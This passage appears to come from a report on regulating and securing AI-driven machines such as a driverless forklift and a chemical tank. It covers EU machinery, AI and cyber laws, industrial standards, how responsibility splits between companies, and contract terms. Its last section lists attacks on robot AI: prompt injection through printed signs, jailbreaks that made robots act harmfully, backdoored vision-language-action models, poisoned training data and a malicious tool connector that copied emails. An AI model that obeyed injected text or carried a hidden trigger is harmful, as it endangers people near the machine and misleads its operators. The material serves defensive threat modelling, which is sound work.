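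The Regulation adds security requirements that the Directive lacks. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and to design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. Two identical robots could therefore be subject to different security requirements if one goes on the market in December and the other in February. A company ordering a machine this winter can avoid the problem by writing the new requirements into the contract.

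Industry associations asked to delay the clauses on corruption and on certain control system records until 11 December 2027. According to IBF Solutions, one reason was that the supporting standard, prEN 50742, was late. The Omnibus of July 2026 amended three articles of the Regulation but did not grant this delay. The *Webinar* notice from the Swedish research institute RISE still gives 20 January 2027 as the date on which the Regulation applies, including its stricter cyber security requirements.

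The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines that contain such systems. The phrase plainly covers systems that keep learning in use. It is less clear whether it covers a model that the manufacturer fixes before sale, so a manufacturer using such a model would be wise to ask an assessment body early. The question may not arise if the robot has conventional protection around its AI, because the learned model then performs no safety function.

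### AI requirements for machinery, postponed to 2028

The AI Act was originally going to apply its high-risk requirements directly to machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to another part of the Act's annexes, so almost none of the Act applies to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

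Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change. In its example, the AI system that should trigger a forklift's emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. According to the article, the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations until the delegated acts apply.

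This is somewhat overstated. Besides the outside assessment, the Regulation requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, and requires their software-based safety systems to record data on safety decisions. But these clauses depend on the same unclear phrase, and they do not cover the quality of training data. The forklift in the example could lawfully go on sale in 2027 without anyone checking whether its training images included people stepping out from behind boxes, unless the manufacturer raised the point in its general risk assessment.

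In the interim, a manufacturer may use standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI meets the Machinery Regulation. This option is of little use so far because the AI requirements it relates to are mostly not in the Regulation yet, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, found only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Eurogip, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

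Other products, such as a lift whose AI system decides whether the door may close, remain under the AI Act itself. The lift's high-risk requirements also start on 2 August 2028. Requirements for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, start on 2 December 2027. All these requirements would otherwise have applied by August 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on standards being ready, so companies should not count on a further extension.

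The high-risk rules do not apply to systems on the market before the relevant date unless someone significantly changes their design. The test applies to each type and model, so a supplier can keep selling new units of an unchanged design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged, which will affect many waterworks.

### Reporting incidents

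Duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are already in force. The Act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. *Nova pravila za strojeve i uređaje*, from the Croatian business publication Lider, lists industrial machines that people can control or monitor remotely among the products affected. The forklift falls under the Act because it receives its jobs from a server. The Act excludes type-approved road vehicles such as the van, whose manufacturer must report on cyber attacks to the approval authority at least once a year under UN Regulation 155.

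The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that, since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. If the forklift's manufacturer learns at nine on Monday morning that intruders are using a flaw in the truck's remote maintenance link, it must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a full notification by nine on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident.

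The duty also covers old machines that the manufacturer no longer supports, according to Commission guidance of July 2026 cited by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A manufacturer need not search its past products for problems, but must report any it learns about. This could be awkward for makers of industrial equipment, which often stays in service for decades.

It is less clear how the duty applies to attacks on the AI itself. If someone sticks a printed pattern on a pallet and the forklift's model misreads it, the attacker has exploited a weakness in the product without breaking into a computer. Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when it is uncertain how to classify an event, and this seems a good case for one. If the model fails to recognise a person and no attacker is involved, the Cyber Resilience Act does not require a report, though ordinary accident reporting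 rules may.

The Act's main requirements, on secure design and vulnerability handling, apply from 11 December 2027. The harmonised standards that would let manufacturers of certain important products assess themselves were not yet available in October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*.

These reporting duties apply to manufacturers. A company that operates a plant in a sector such as chemicals or drinking water may have separate reporting duties under national laws that implement the EU's NIS2 Directive on the security of important services.

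### A process plant

The chemical tank is part of an installation assembled on site from many suppliers' products, so no single product law covers all of it. Product law applies to the individual pieces, such as the controller, and workplace and major-hazard law applies to the site. If the site holds large enough quantities of dangerous substances, the EU's Seveso III Directive requires the operator to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. Britain has similar rules in the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. The AI Act's high-risk list includes water supply but not chemical production, so it probably doesn't cover the tank's AI system, though it could cover a similar system at a waterworks.

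Standards contain most of the detailed requirements. IEC 61508 sets out how to specify, build and maintain electronic systems that perform safety functions, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs) to specify how reliable a safety function must be. A SIL 1 function that rarely has to act may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times when needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter. If the switch that closes the tank's inlet works independently of the AI system that sets the inflow, only the switch needs a SIL.

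IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant owners, system integrators and component suppliers. Neither IEC 62443 nor IEC 61508 is law, but regulators often treat such standards as evidence of good practice, and plant owners who ignore them will have to explain what they did instead.

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the closest thing to a bridge between these standards and AI. It is voluntary and overrides no existing obligation. Its scope is machine learning, large language models and AI agents, although owners can apply it to older kinds of automation too. It has four principles:

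- **Understand AI.** Owners learn how AI can fail in a plant, train their staff and check that developers built the system securely.
- **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Owners ask whether they need AI at all or whether an established technology would do the job. They also protect plant data and find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment.
- **Establish governance and assurance.** Owners decide who is accountable, fit AI into existing security procedures and test it away from the live plant first.
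- **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Owners monitor the AI, keep people involved in important decisions and plan for its failure.

The advice on suppliers is particularly useful for contracts. It recommends asking where a supplier hosts its models, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and under what conditions the operator can switch off the AI features. The guidance is weaker on AI that controls equipment. Both worked examples are about forecasting maintenance, and in one the AI can only read plant data. An owner who wants AI to set the tank's inflow therefore has good general advice but no example to follow.

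NIST may eventually provide one. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile that will apply NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and resistance to attack. The note's examples of trustworthy systems include robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers", which respond to the same fault in the same way every time. NIST is still asking readers which existing policies need reinterpreting before they make sense for AI in infrastructure.

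No draft of the profile seems to have appeared. The programme page, NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, was last updated on 30 September 2026 and mentions a different document open for comment, but not the profile. Searching for "super intelligence" as well may help find a draft, because an executive order of 29 September directed the use of that term and NIST is changing its communications to match.

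### Whether IEC 62443 is enough

Scott Reynolds told Food Engineering, in *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, that a plant following the IEC 62443 series "should have little risk from embedded AI". Reynolds is a past president of the International Society of Automation, the professional body behind the series.

Reynolds bases the argument on zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. The owner lists the communications that each conduit may carry, and everything else is blocked by default. If an AI feature in a supplier's new controller tries to send plant data to a cloud service, the connection fails because nobody approved it.

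This is a good answer to a common problem. The same article cites a 2025 IBM survey in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. But those were attacks on business systems, and the most common ones came through compromised applications, plug-ins and software interfaces, which the owner has often deliberately allowed to connect.

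The argument fails in the tank example. The tank's AI system has to send setpoints to the controller, so the owner approves a conduit for them. Suppose normal production uses setpoints from 20 to 40 litres a minute, the next stage is drawing 25, and the tank has 600 litres of free space. An intruder who controls the AI server sends a setpoint of 40. The message comes from the approved computer, over the approved conduit, in the approved format. The tank gains 15 litres a minute and overflows after 40 minutes. The same thing happens without an intruder if the model overestimates demand.

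Reynolds could reply that IEC 62443 covers more than zones, since one part requires control systems to check the content of inputs and to be able to set outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. A plant that applied this well would reject a setpoint of 400 but still accept 40, which is a good setpoint on most days. Whether 40 is safe depends on the tank's level and outflow at that moment, and process engineers have to work that out.

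Others in the article make nearly the same point. Lauren Blocker of the automation company Rockwell warns that unexpected changes can be a sign of compromise even when they come through authenticated accounts, and Mike Carr of the security company Xona Systems wants human approval for changes that AI recommends in critical infrastructure. CISA advises plants to push data out to AI systems without giving those systems standing access to the plant. For a maintenance forecast, this removes most of the danger, so Reynolds's view is close to right. That view becomes less accurate as the AI gains authority, because each command it is allowed to give needs an approved route into the plant.

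An owner should therefore use IEC 62443 to control who can communicate with the tank's controller, and IEC 61511 to make sure the tank does not overflow when an approved sender gives a bad instruction.

### The rules in December 2026

The table lists the main rules by legal force. "Voluntary" means that no law directly requires compliance with the document, though a contract or a regulator may.

| Rule | Scope | Legal force | Date |
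|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Machines sold in the EU, including forklifts and robots | Law | Applies until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | The same machines, with new security requirements | Law | From 20 January 2027; added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Connected products sold in the EU, except type-approved road vehicles and some others | Law | Since 11 September 2026 |
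| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same products | Law | From 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex III high-risk rules | Listed uses, including safety components in water and energy supply | Law | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex I high-risk rules | Safety components in products such as lifts; machinery and road vehicles mostly exempt | Law | From 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cyber security of road vehicles | Condition of EU type approval | All new vehicles since July 2024 |
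| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates in road vehicles | Condition of EU type approval | All new vehicles since July 2024 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Security engineering for road vehicles | Voluntary standard | Published 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Published December 2024 |
| ISO 10218 | Safety of industrial robots and their installations | Voluntary standard | Revised 2025 |
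| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Voluntary standard | Second edition 2010 |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Voluntary series | Parts published separately |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Information only | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements, guidance and examples to follow TR 5469 | None yet | In preparation |
| CISA's OT guidance | AI in critical infrastructure plants | Voluntary guidance | Published December 2025 |
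| NIST's infrastructure profile | Trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure | None yet; will be voluntary | Concept note April 2026 |

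## Assigning responsibility for the machine's security

The AI security code assigns most of its duties to Developers, to System Operators or to both. For a chatbot, these are often two companies, but six could share the work on a warehouse forklift, and several of them would count as System Operators. These companies have to agree who does what and check that each can do its part before anyone can judge whether the forklift complies.

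### Five groups and where they overlap

ETSI's standard defines five stakeholder groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, maintain it, or deploy it for others under contract. Data Custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it, or set the policies for its use. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. Affected Entities are people and technologies that may never interact with it. One organisation can belong to several groups, so a company that builds a robot for its own factory is both a Developer and a System Operator.

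The draft code had only four groups, and they were a weak point. Of the 109 people and organisations that gave DSIT an opinion, 62% accepted the groups and 29% did not. The groups received less support than any of the principles.

The IET asked whether the end-user of a driverless farm vehicle is its driver or its operator. Under the adopted definitions, a farm company that deploys a driverless tractor is a System Operator, and the employee in the cab is an End-user. The End-user is harder to identify when the cab is empty. The closest thing a driverless forklift has to a user is the supervisor who sends it jobs, who may be far away from it, and the people it could hit don't use it at all.

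The word "operator" adds to the confusion because in the code it usually means a company, while in a chemical plant it means the person at the control screen. The IET pointed out that people normally think of system operators as end-users, and suggested the term "system integrators" instead.

The IET also asked who controls the data when a machine learns unsupervised, from data nobody has labelled. DSIT renamed the role from "data controller" to "data custodian", because the first term has its own meaning in data protection law, but it did not answer the question. The forklift might adjust its model using images it collects in the aisles. The warehouse decides where the forklift drives, which determines what images it collects, while the manufacturer decides which images it keeps and how they change the model. ETSI allows for several custodians, but its example is about data from different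 sources, whereas here two companies control different aspects of the same data. The contract should make one of them responsible for approving what the forklift learns from. The manufacturer is the better choice if only its engineers can inspect the learning or switch it off.

Whether a maintenance contractor counts as a System Operator depends on which document applies. The DSIT version includes only those who embed or deploy AI. ETSI added "ongoing maintenance", so its definition also includes a contractor who maintains the truck's software. A dealer who resells trucks without developing or deploying the AI is probably outside the code altogether.

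### A bystander fits no category

DSIT added Affected Entities after respondents to the call for views said that "end-user" left out both technology affected by AI and consumers affected by the creation or use of an AI system. This suggests that DSIT wanted to include more people, but the definition covers only individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output.

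If the forklift hits a visiting lorry driver, the driver is not an Affected Entity, because he or she is directly affected, and is not an End-user, because he or she was not using the forklift. Read literally, the Affected Entity category includes a customer whose delivery is late because of the collision but excludes the injured driver. The "not" in the definition may be a drafting mistake, or DSIT may have meant "indirectly affected". The phrase appears in DSIT's response, the UK Code and the European Standard, so nobody corrected it during 2025.

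The immediate loss to the lorry driver is small. Only one of ETSI's provisions mentions Affected Entities. It recommends that Developers and System Operators support Affected Entities and End-users during and after a cyber security incident, and agree the process in contracts with End-users. A passer-by has no such contract, but safety law protects the lorry driver however they are classified under the code.

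More seriously, an assessor could work through the five groups without considering the people most at risk. A company can prevent this by defining affected people in its own documents as anyone the machine could injure or whose work it could disrupt. Its incident plan should then cover first aid, a telephone number on the truck, and who will tell an injured visitor what happened.

### Roles in industrial and road vehicle rules

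IEC 62443, the series on industrial control system security, divides the work differently. A product supplier makes and supports equipment or software. An integration service provider designs, installs and tests the system on site, and a maintenance service provider looks after it. The asset owner runs the system. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), the asset owner is accountable for the cyber security risk and must document who holds each role. One organisation can hold several roles, and a supplier often integrates its own product and does some of the maintenance.

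When a running system needs a change under this scheme, the product supplier provides the update, the maintenance provider follows the change procedure, and the asset owner approves the change request. The alliance took these steps from a committee draft, so the details may have changed. IEC (2025) has since published a specification that applies the same roles to internet-connected industrial systems.

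The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts more responsibility on the company behind the technology, though its licensing scheme was not yet in force in May 2026. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. A public register will name this entity. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Regulations may require each company to nominate someone, with their consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government.

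The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also answers the IET's question for vehicles on the road. Someone in the driving seat is the driver until the self-driving feature takes over, and then becomes the "user-in-charge". With some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. But the Act only authorises vehicles meant to use roads at least some of the time, so it covers neither the forklift nor a tractor that never leaves the farm.

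IEC 62443 covers security and the Act mainly covers driving, but security and driving are hard to separate in a learned model because an attacker who corrupts the model also changes how the vehicle drives. The Act's approach suits such a model better, since a warehouse can't inspect or retrain it. But the manufacturer won't know when someone has moved a rack or blocked an aisle. It would be reasonable to hold the manufacturer accountable for whether the forklift drives safely within stated limits, and the warehouse owner accountable for keeping it within them.

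The UK government has not yet worked out how companies should share security duties for road vehicles. Its December 2025 paper, *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*, suggests that dual responsibility for cyber security, which arises when several companies build a vehicle in stages, may not work for automated vehicles. It asks how manufacturers, suppliers of driving systems and operators should manage their relationships. It also notes that UN Regulation 155 covers the vehicle but not the operator's control centre.

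### Six companies and one forklift

The first table shows how the companies behind the forklift fit the two industrial schemes.

| Company | Its work | Role in ETSI's standard | Role in IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trains the driving model | Developer | Product supplier |
| Forklift manufacturer | Builds the truck and digitally signs its software | Developer | Product supplier |
| Integrator | Maps the site and connects the job server | System Operator; also Developer if it adapts the model | Integration service provider |
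| Warehouse owner | Runs the trucks | System Operator | Asset owner |
| Remote operator | Helps stuck trucks from a control room elsewhere | Unclear; its staff are End-users | Shares the asset owner's operating role |
| Maintenance contractor | Services the trucks and installs updates | System Operator | Maintenance service provider |

At least three of the six are System Operators. The standard requires System Operators to log system and user actions, so these companies all have the same duty, and any of them might leave it to the others.

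The second table assigns each power over the truck to one accountable company. Patching and reporting have two rows each because each involves two separate decisions.

| Power | Model maker | Forklift manufacturer | Integrator | Warehouse owner | Remote operator | Maintenance contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a truck | – | Builds the stop system | Tests it on site | Accountable; lets anyone on the floor press stop | Can also stop a truck | Can lock a truck out of use |
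| Supply a patch | Corrects the model | Accountable; tests and signs the patch | – | Reports faults | Reports faults | Reports faults |
| Approve a patch for the site | – | Provides test results | Repeats the site tests | Accountable; accepts or refuses it | Gets advance notice | Installs it |
| Change limits | Advises on what the model can handle | Fixes a maximum for all sites | Proposes limits for this site | Accountable; approves them | – | – |
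| Read logs | Receives extracts | Provides software to read them | Sets up storage | Accountable; keeps a full copy | Sees live data | Reads fault codes |
| Report a security incident | Tells the manufacturer | Accountable; tells the authorities | Tells the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer |
| Report an injury | – | Helps interpret the data | – | Accountable; tells the authorities | Saves its recordings | Leaves the truck as it is |

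A warehouse owner that has its own legal duty to report security incidents would need another row.

The accountable company must have the means to act. The warehouse owner can't approve patches if the trucks install them automatically overnight, and can't keep a full log if the only copy is on the manufacturer's cloud service. The final version of the table should also name a job holder and a deputy for each shift, because someone who needs a decision during the night has to know whom to contact, not just which company is responsible.

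Logs also help establish responsibility after an accident. CISA advises owners to record the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Investigators can then tell whether the AI, the remote operator or a technician gave a command. For road vehicles, the UK government is considering requiring the holder of the data to keep the main records for 39 months. That covers the three years in which an injured person can bring a claim, plus three months to retrieve the data. A warehouse could adopt the same period.

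The IET wanted the code to make clear that organisations may not transfer their roles, or the associated risks, to anyone else. Such a ban would be impractical if it stopped them from using contractors. The UK government's plan for road vehicles is more workable because a licensed operator may contract out maintenance or even remote operations but keeps the ultimate legal responsibility. Similarly, the warehouse owner can pay a contractor to install patches but still has to know which version each truck is running.

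### Signs of a bad allocation

Suppose the model maker improves the forklift's ability to recognise people and tests the new version on a library of images. The manufacturer accepts those results, checks that the patch installs correctly and signs it. The contractor installs it because the signature is valid, and the warehouse owner assumes that somebody has tested it on a forklift. But the new model takes 0.2 seconds longer to run, and nobody has measured how this affects the forklift's stopping distance. At 2 metres per second, the forklift now travels an extra 0.4 metres before it starts to brake.

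ETSI's standard doesn't rule out updates that nobody validates. It requires both Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so each company could assume that another's tests were enough. It only recommends that Developers repeat security testing after a major update. An assessor can check for this problem by asking for the test report on the last update and the name of the person who accepted it. If the report covers only images, or two companies each say the other has it, nobody is validating updates.

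Another bad sign is a contract that gives the job of stopping the machine to someone who can't do it in time. For example, a remote operator might have to stop a forklift whenever a person is in danger. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives someone in the driving seat at least 10 seconds to take over. At 2 metres per second, the forklift covers 20 metres in that time, and a remote operator watching several forklifts may not be much quicker. If the network fails, the operator can't stop the forklift remotely. Protection on the forklift therefore has to prevent the collision, and the remote stop is useful mainly when a forklift is behaving oddly with nobody nearby.

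The contract should specify what else the remote operator may do. The UK government distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant might identify an object or suggest a route, but the driving system keeps final responsibility for how the vehicle moves. A remote driver steers and brakes. Remote driving is useful for recovering a broken-down truck, but it could also let an attacker who gets into the control room drive the vehicle.

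At the chemical tank, the operator on shift might be responsible for preventing an overflow, while only the AI supplier can disconnect the AI system from the controller. If inflow exceeds outflow by 10 litres a minute and the tank has 600 litres of free space, the operator has an hour to act. If the problem starts at three in the morning and the supplier's help desk opens at nine, the operator can't reach the help desk in time.

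### What to ask for in the contract

An owner has the best chance of getting these powers before signing the purchase contract. CISA and its partners advise owners to negotiate for explicit details of a product's AI features. They also recommend asking for a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components, and for information about where the AI models come from. The warehouse owner would then learn that a separate company made the forklift's model.

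CISA also wants suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes further than the usual disclosure of security flaws. If the manufacturer discovered that the forklift sometimes failed to detect people in orange vests, it would have to tell the warehouse owner even if no attacker could exploit the problem.

The owner should have a data policy that covers whether the supplier may train models on the owner's data, where the data stays, which routes it travels, and how the supplier encrypts and stores it. If the AI runs in the cloud, the cloud contract should set out each side's AI security responsibilities, including access controls, incident response and audits.

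CISA suggests contract terms on working without a constant internet connection and on switching off AI features. These terms help the owner keep control, and CISA wants the operator to be able to switch the features off. With that ability in the contract, the operator at the chemical tank would not have to wait for the help desk.

The forklift's owner should add two terms that are missing from CISA's list of supplier terms. The supplier must get the owner's approval before changing a model, and the contract must state who may change operating limits. The contract should also entitle the owner to a full copy of the logs in a readable format and to test results for each patch, including stopping distances. ETSI requires Developers to have contingency plans for when they cannot provide updates, and the owner should ask for a copy because the manufacturer may stop supporting the truck while it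 is still in use.

A manufacturer may reasonably object that waiting for approval would delay urgent security fixes, but the owner can take the trucks out of service or run them more slowly until someone has tested the patch. A small warehouse may not have enough bargaining power to get all these terms. If the supplier refuses to provide test results or a way to switch off the AI, the warehouse should at least refuse any clause that makes it accountable for validating updates or stopping the truck.

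## Listing the attacks: networks, sensors, instructions and training data

Two of the three attacks named in the AI security code would not change how a machine moves, so an analyst does better to start from the control loop. The analyst follows the loop from sensor to actuator and asks at each point what an attacker could change, what access they would need, and whether existing security measures would stop them.

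### Six points on the loop

The analyst starts by drawing the loop as installed, including everything that feeds it from outside, such as the job server, the site map and the supplier's update service. The analyst then lists every input at six points: what the machine senses, what instructions it receives, what it has learned, what computes the command, what carries the command and what moves. Beside each input, the analyst notes who can influence it, with or without permission. For example, anyone who can put a sticker on a pallet can influence the input to the forklift's camera.

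Most attacks need network access, physical proximity or supply-chain access, meaning a way to tamper with something before its owner receives it. In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) sort attackers into opportunists with public tools, sophisticated groups with their own generative models, insiders, and those who compromise a supplier. Insiders are easy to leave off a list organised around break-ins because some, such as maintenance technicians, already have access.

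Encryption and access control don't check whether data is true. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data in transit, and with authentication it also shows who sent the data and that nobody altered it. Access control limits who may use a system. Neither would help if someone held a false sign in front of the forklift, because the camera would record the sign accurately and send the image to the model over a protected cable.

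| Point on the loop | Attack on the forklift | Attack on the tank | Access needed | Where encryption and access control fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Objects or patterns in the aisle mislead the cameras or scanner | Someone tampers with the level sensor so that it reads low | Physical proximity | The false reading comes from a legitimate sensor |
| What it is told | An intruder on the job server sends a truck down a closed aisle | A caller with a cloned voice persuades the operator to allow a higher flow | Network access, or contact with someone who gives instructions | The order comes from an authorised source |
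| What it has learned | Altered training images teach the model to ignore orange vests | False records in the data archive make high inflows look normal | Access to the training data or the model's supplier | A signature shows who supplied a model, not how it behaves |
| What computes the command | A malicious software package runs on the truck's computer | An intruder takes over the AI server | Supply-chain or network access | The malicious code runs inside the protected computer |
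| What carries the command | Someone jams the radio link to the job server | An intruder on the plant network alters a setpoint on its way | Radio range or network access | Authentication catches altered messages but does not prevent jamming |
| What moves | Someone damages a brake | Someone jams the inlet valve open | Physical access, perhaps under cover of maintenance | The command is genuine, but the equipment doesn't carry it out |

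Published models of robot architecture can help check the finished list. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers. An analyst standing beside the forklift is most likely to miss the top layer, which holds cloud services, updates and shared training data. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) uses seven layers, with human supervision at the top. An attacker can target that layer without tampering with a truck, by flooding the warehouse supervisor with false alarms.

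The list should include attacks that merely stop the machine. A separate analysis should determine which of the listed attacks can hurt someone.

### False readings from genuine sensors

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou and colleagues (2024) attacked a driverless car's forecasts of where other vehicles would go. They placed a few objects at chosen spots in the scene, without altering the forecasting model. The objects distorted what the car detected with its LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, so the car misjudged another vehicle's position and then its future path. The highest collision rate, calculated from a public dataset of recorded driving, was 63%. They also demonstrated the attack on a real test car.

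Lou's experiment shows why the analyst has to follow a false reading around the whole loop. An analyst who looked only at the forecasting model would find nothing wrong with it. In the general pattern that Surve and colleagues describe, bad sensor data distorts the machine's estimate of its situation, the estimate changes the decision, and the harm appears at the actuator.

A false reading can also occur without an attacker. Feng and colleagues point out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same failure. An operator who already has a list of sensor faults can therefore check which of them someone could cause on purpose. For example, if shrink-wrapped pallets accidentally confuse the forklift's scanner, someone could also use them to confuse it deliberately.

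Attackers have caused physical damage this way outside the laboratory. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in 2025 because a state jammed GPS signals, according to *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026). Better passwords on the ship's computers would not have prevented the grounding. Ginter, Hale and Walhof conclude that important external inputs need several independent checks.

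For the chemical tank, the attacker may prefer to forge readings on the network, where authentication between the sensor and the controller does help. Without authentication, the forgery could be hard to spot. Older attacks often replayed recorded readings, and a tank level that repeats exactly is at least suspicious. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative models can produce new sensor data, such as temperature readings, that obeys the laws of physics and so gets past ordinary anomaly detectors.

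### Instructions, from job orders to signs

Some robots now take orders in ordinary language. A language model, or a vision-language model that also interprets images, turns a request such as "fetch the blue pallet" into a plan. But the model may treat any text it comes across as an instruction.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker alters the task before it reaches the robot, for instance by compromising a task queue such as the forklift's job server. In indirect injection, the attacker puts a printed notice or label where the robot will read it. Only direct injection requires access to a computer. The researchers tested indirect injection by adding the hostile text to the robot's observations without having a camera read it, so they describe their success rates as an upper bound.

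*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that use signs read through a camera. The method searches for wording, colours, size and placement that work across many views of a scene, because an attacker cannot know exactly which image the vehicle will take. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts against an agent that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving agent and 72.8% against a drone choosing an emergency landing site. On a real robotic vehicle, the best rate was at least 87%.

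These are the highest rates for each task, and success means that the model produced the output the attacker wanted, not that a vehicle crashed. The attacker also needs to know the task and the model's standing instructions, and must be able to test signs on the model beforehand. A sign that simply states an order often fails. In one test, a driving agent built on GPT-4o stopped for the pedestrians in front of it despite a sign reading "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the agent drove on.

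The forklift in this example would probably not respond to such a sign, because its model recognises pallets, racks and people and does not interpret sentences. Burbano and colleagues say that simpler perception systems are not vulnerable to the attack. A buyer should ask whether a language model influences driving decisions, and ask again at each major update, because a supplier could add one to make the truck easier to instruct.

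Filtering out hostile language stops only some attacks. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes earlier research, called Blindfold, in which apparently harmless wording concealed an unsafe physical effect. An instruction such as "Take the pallet to bay 12" is polite but dangerous if somebody is kneeling there. The paper also covers attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped or distracted. These can be dangerous for a forklift, which may tip over in a hard stop.

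A person with permission to instruct the robot may also abuse that permission, and access control does not prevent this. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots run by large general-purpose models, cites a demonstration by Robey and colleagues on a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, and a robot dog, the Unitree Go2. Both robots carried out harmful actions after the researchers jailbroke them, that is, used carefully constructed prompts to get past the model's safeguards.

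The tank has no such interface, but its operator takes telephone calls. Hatami and colleagues list voice cloning as one way to impersonate an authorised person. If a caller with a familiar voice asks the night operator to widen the AI system's permitted range, the operator will log in with a valid password and make the change. The threat list should include that call as an instruction to the machine, even though it is made by telephone.

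### Models that arrive already corrupted

A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions directly into robot movements, without a separate planning program. In *BadVLA*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) in such models. In their tests, the backdoor worked nearly every time, and without the trigger the models performed almost as well as before. An owner who ran normal acceptance tests on such a model would have no reason to reject it.

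A digital signature offers little protection against tampering that happened before the model was signed. Suppose the forklift's model maker starts from a free model that someone has already corrupted, trains it further on warehouse images and passes it to the manufacturer, which signs it in good faith. The signature is valid, so the forklift installs the corrupted model. The analyst therefore needs to know where the model and its training data came from, and who could have altered them before signing.

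A model that hasn't been tampered with can still be attacked. Taowen Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, put a small patterned patch in a robot's camera view and reduced its success at simulated tasks by up to 100%. This attack belongs under sensing in the threat list because the attacker needs to get near the robot but doesn't need to interfere with its training. It needs a separate entry from the backdoor because installing a clean copy of the model removes only the backdoor.

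The distinction blurs when a system keeps learning in use. If the forklift adjusts its model using images from the aisles, anyone who can walk into the warehouse can influence its training data, and could stage a misleading scene often enough for the forklift to learn from it. The tank's AI system learns from the plant's data archive. An intruder in the archive might alter old records months before the next training run, and the logs of the intrusion may be gone by then.

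### Computers, links and moving parts

The computer that works out the command is open to the usual attacks on software, including attacks through its suppliers. The review by Gong and colleagues includes a case of a trojanised version of SROS2, a package meant to add security to robots. AI agents that use outside tools can also be attacked through their connections to those tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to tools and data. Hatami and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a malicious update to one such connection secretly copied every email it processed to an attacker. If the tank's AI system fetched its demand forecast through a similar connection, a malicious update could inflate the forecast and cause the AI system itself to raise the inflow.

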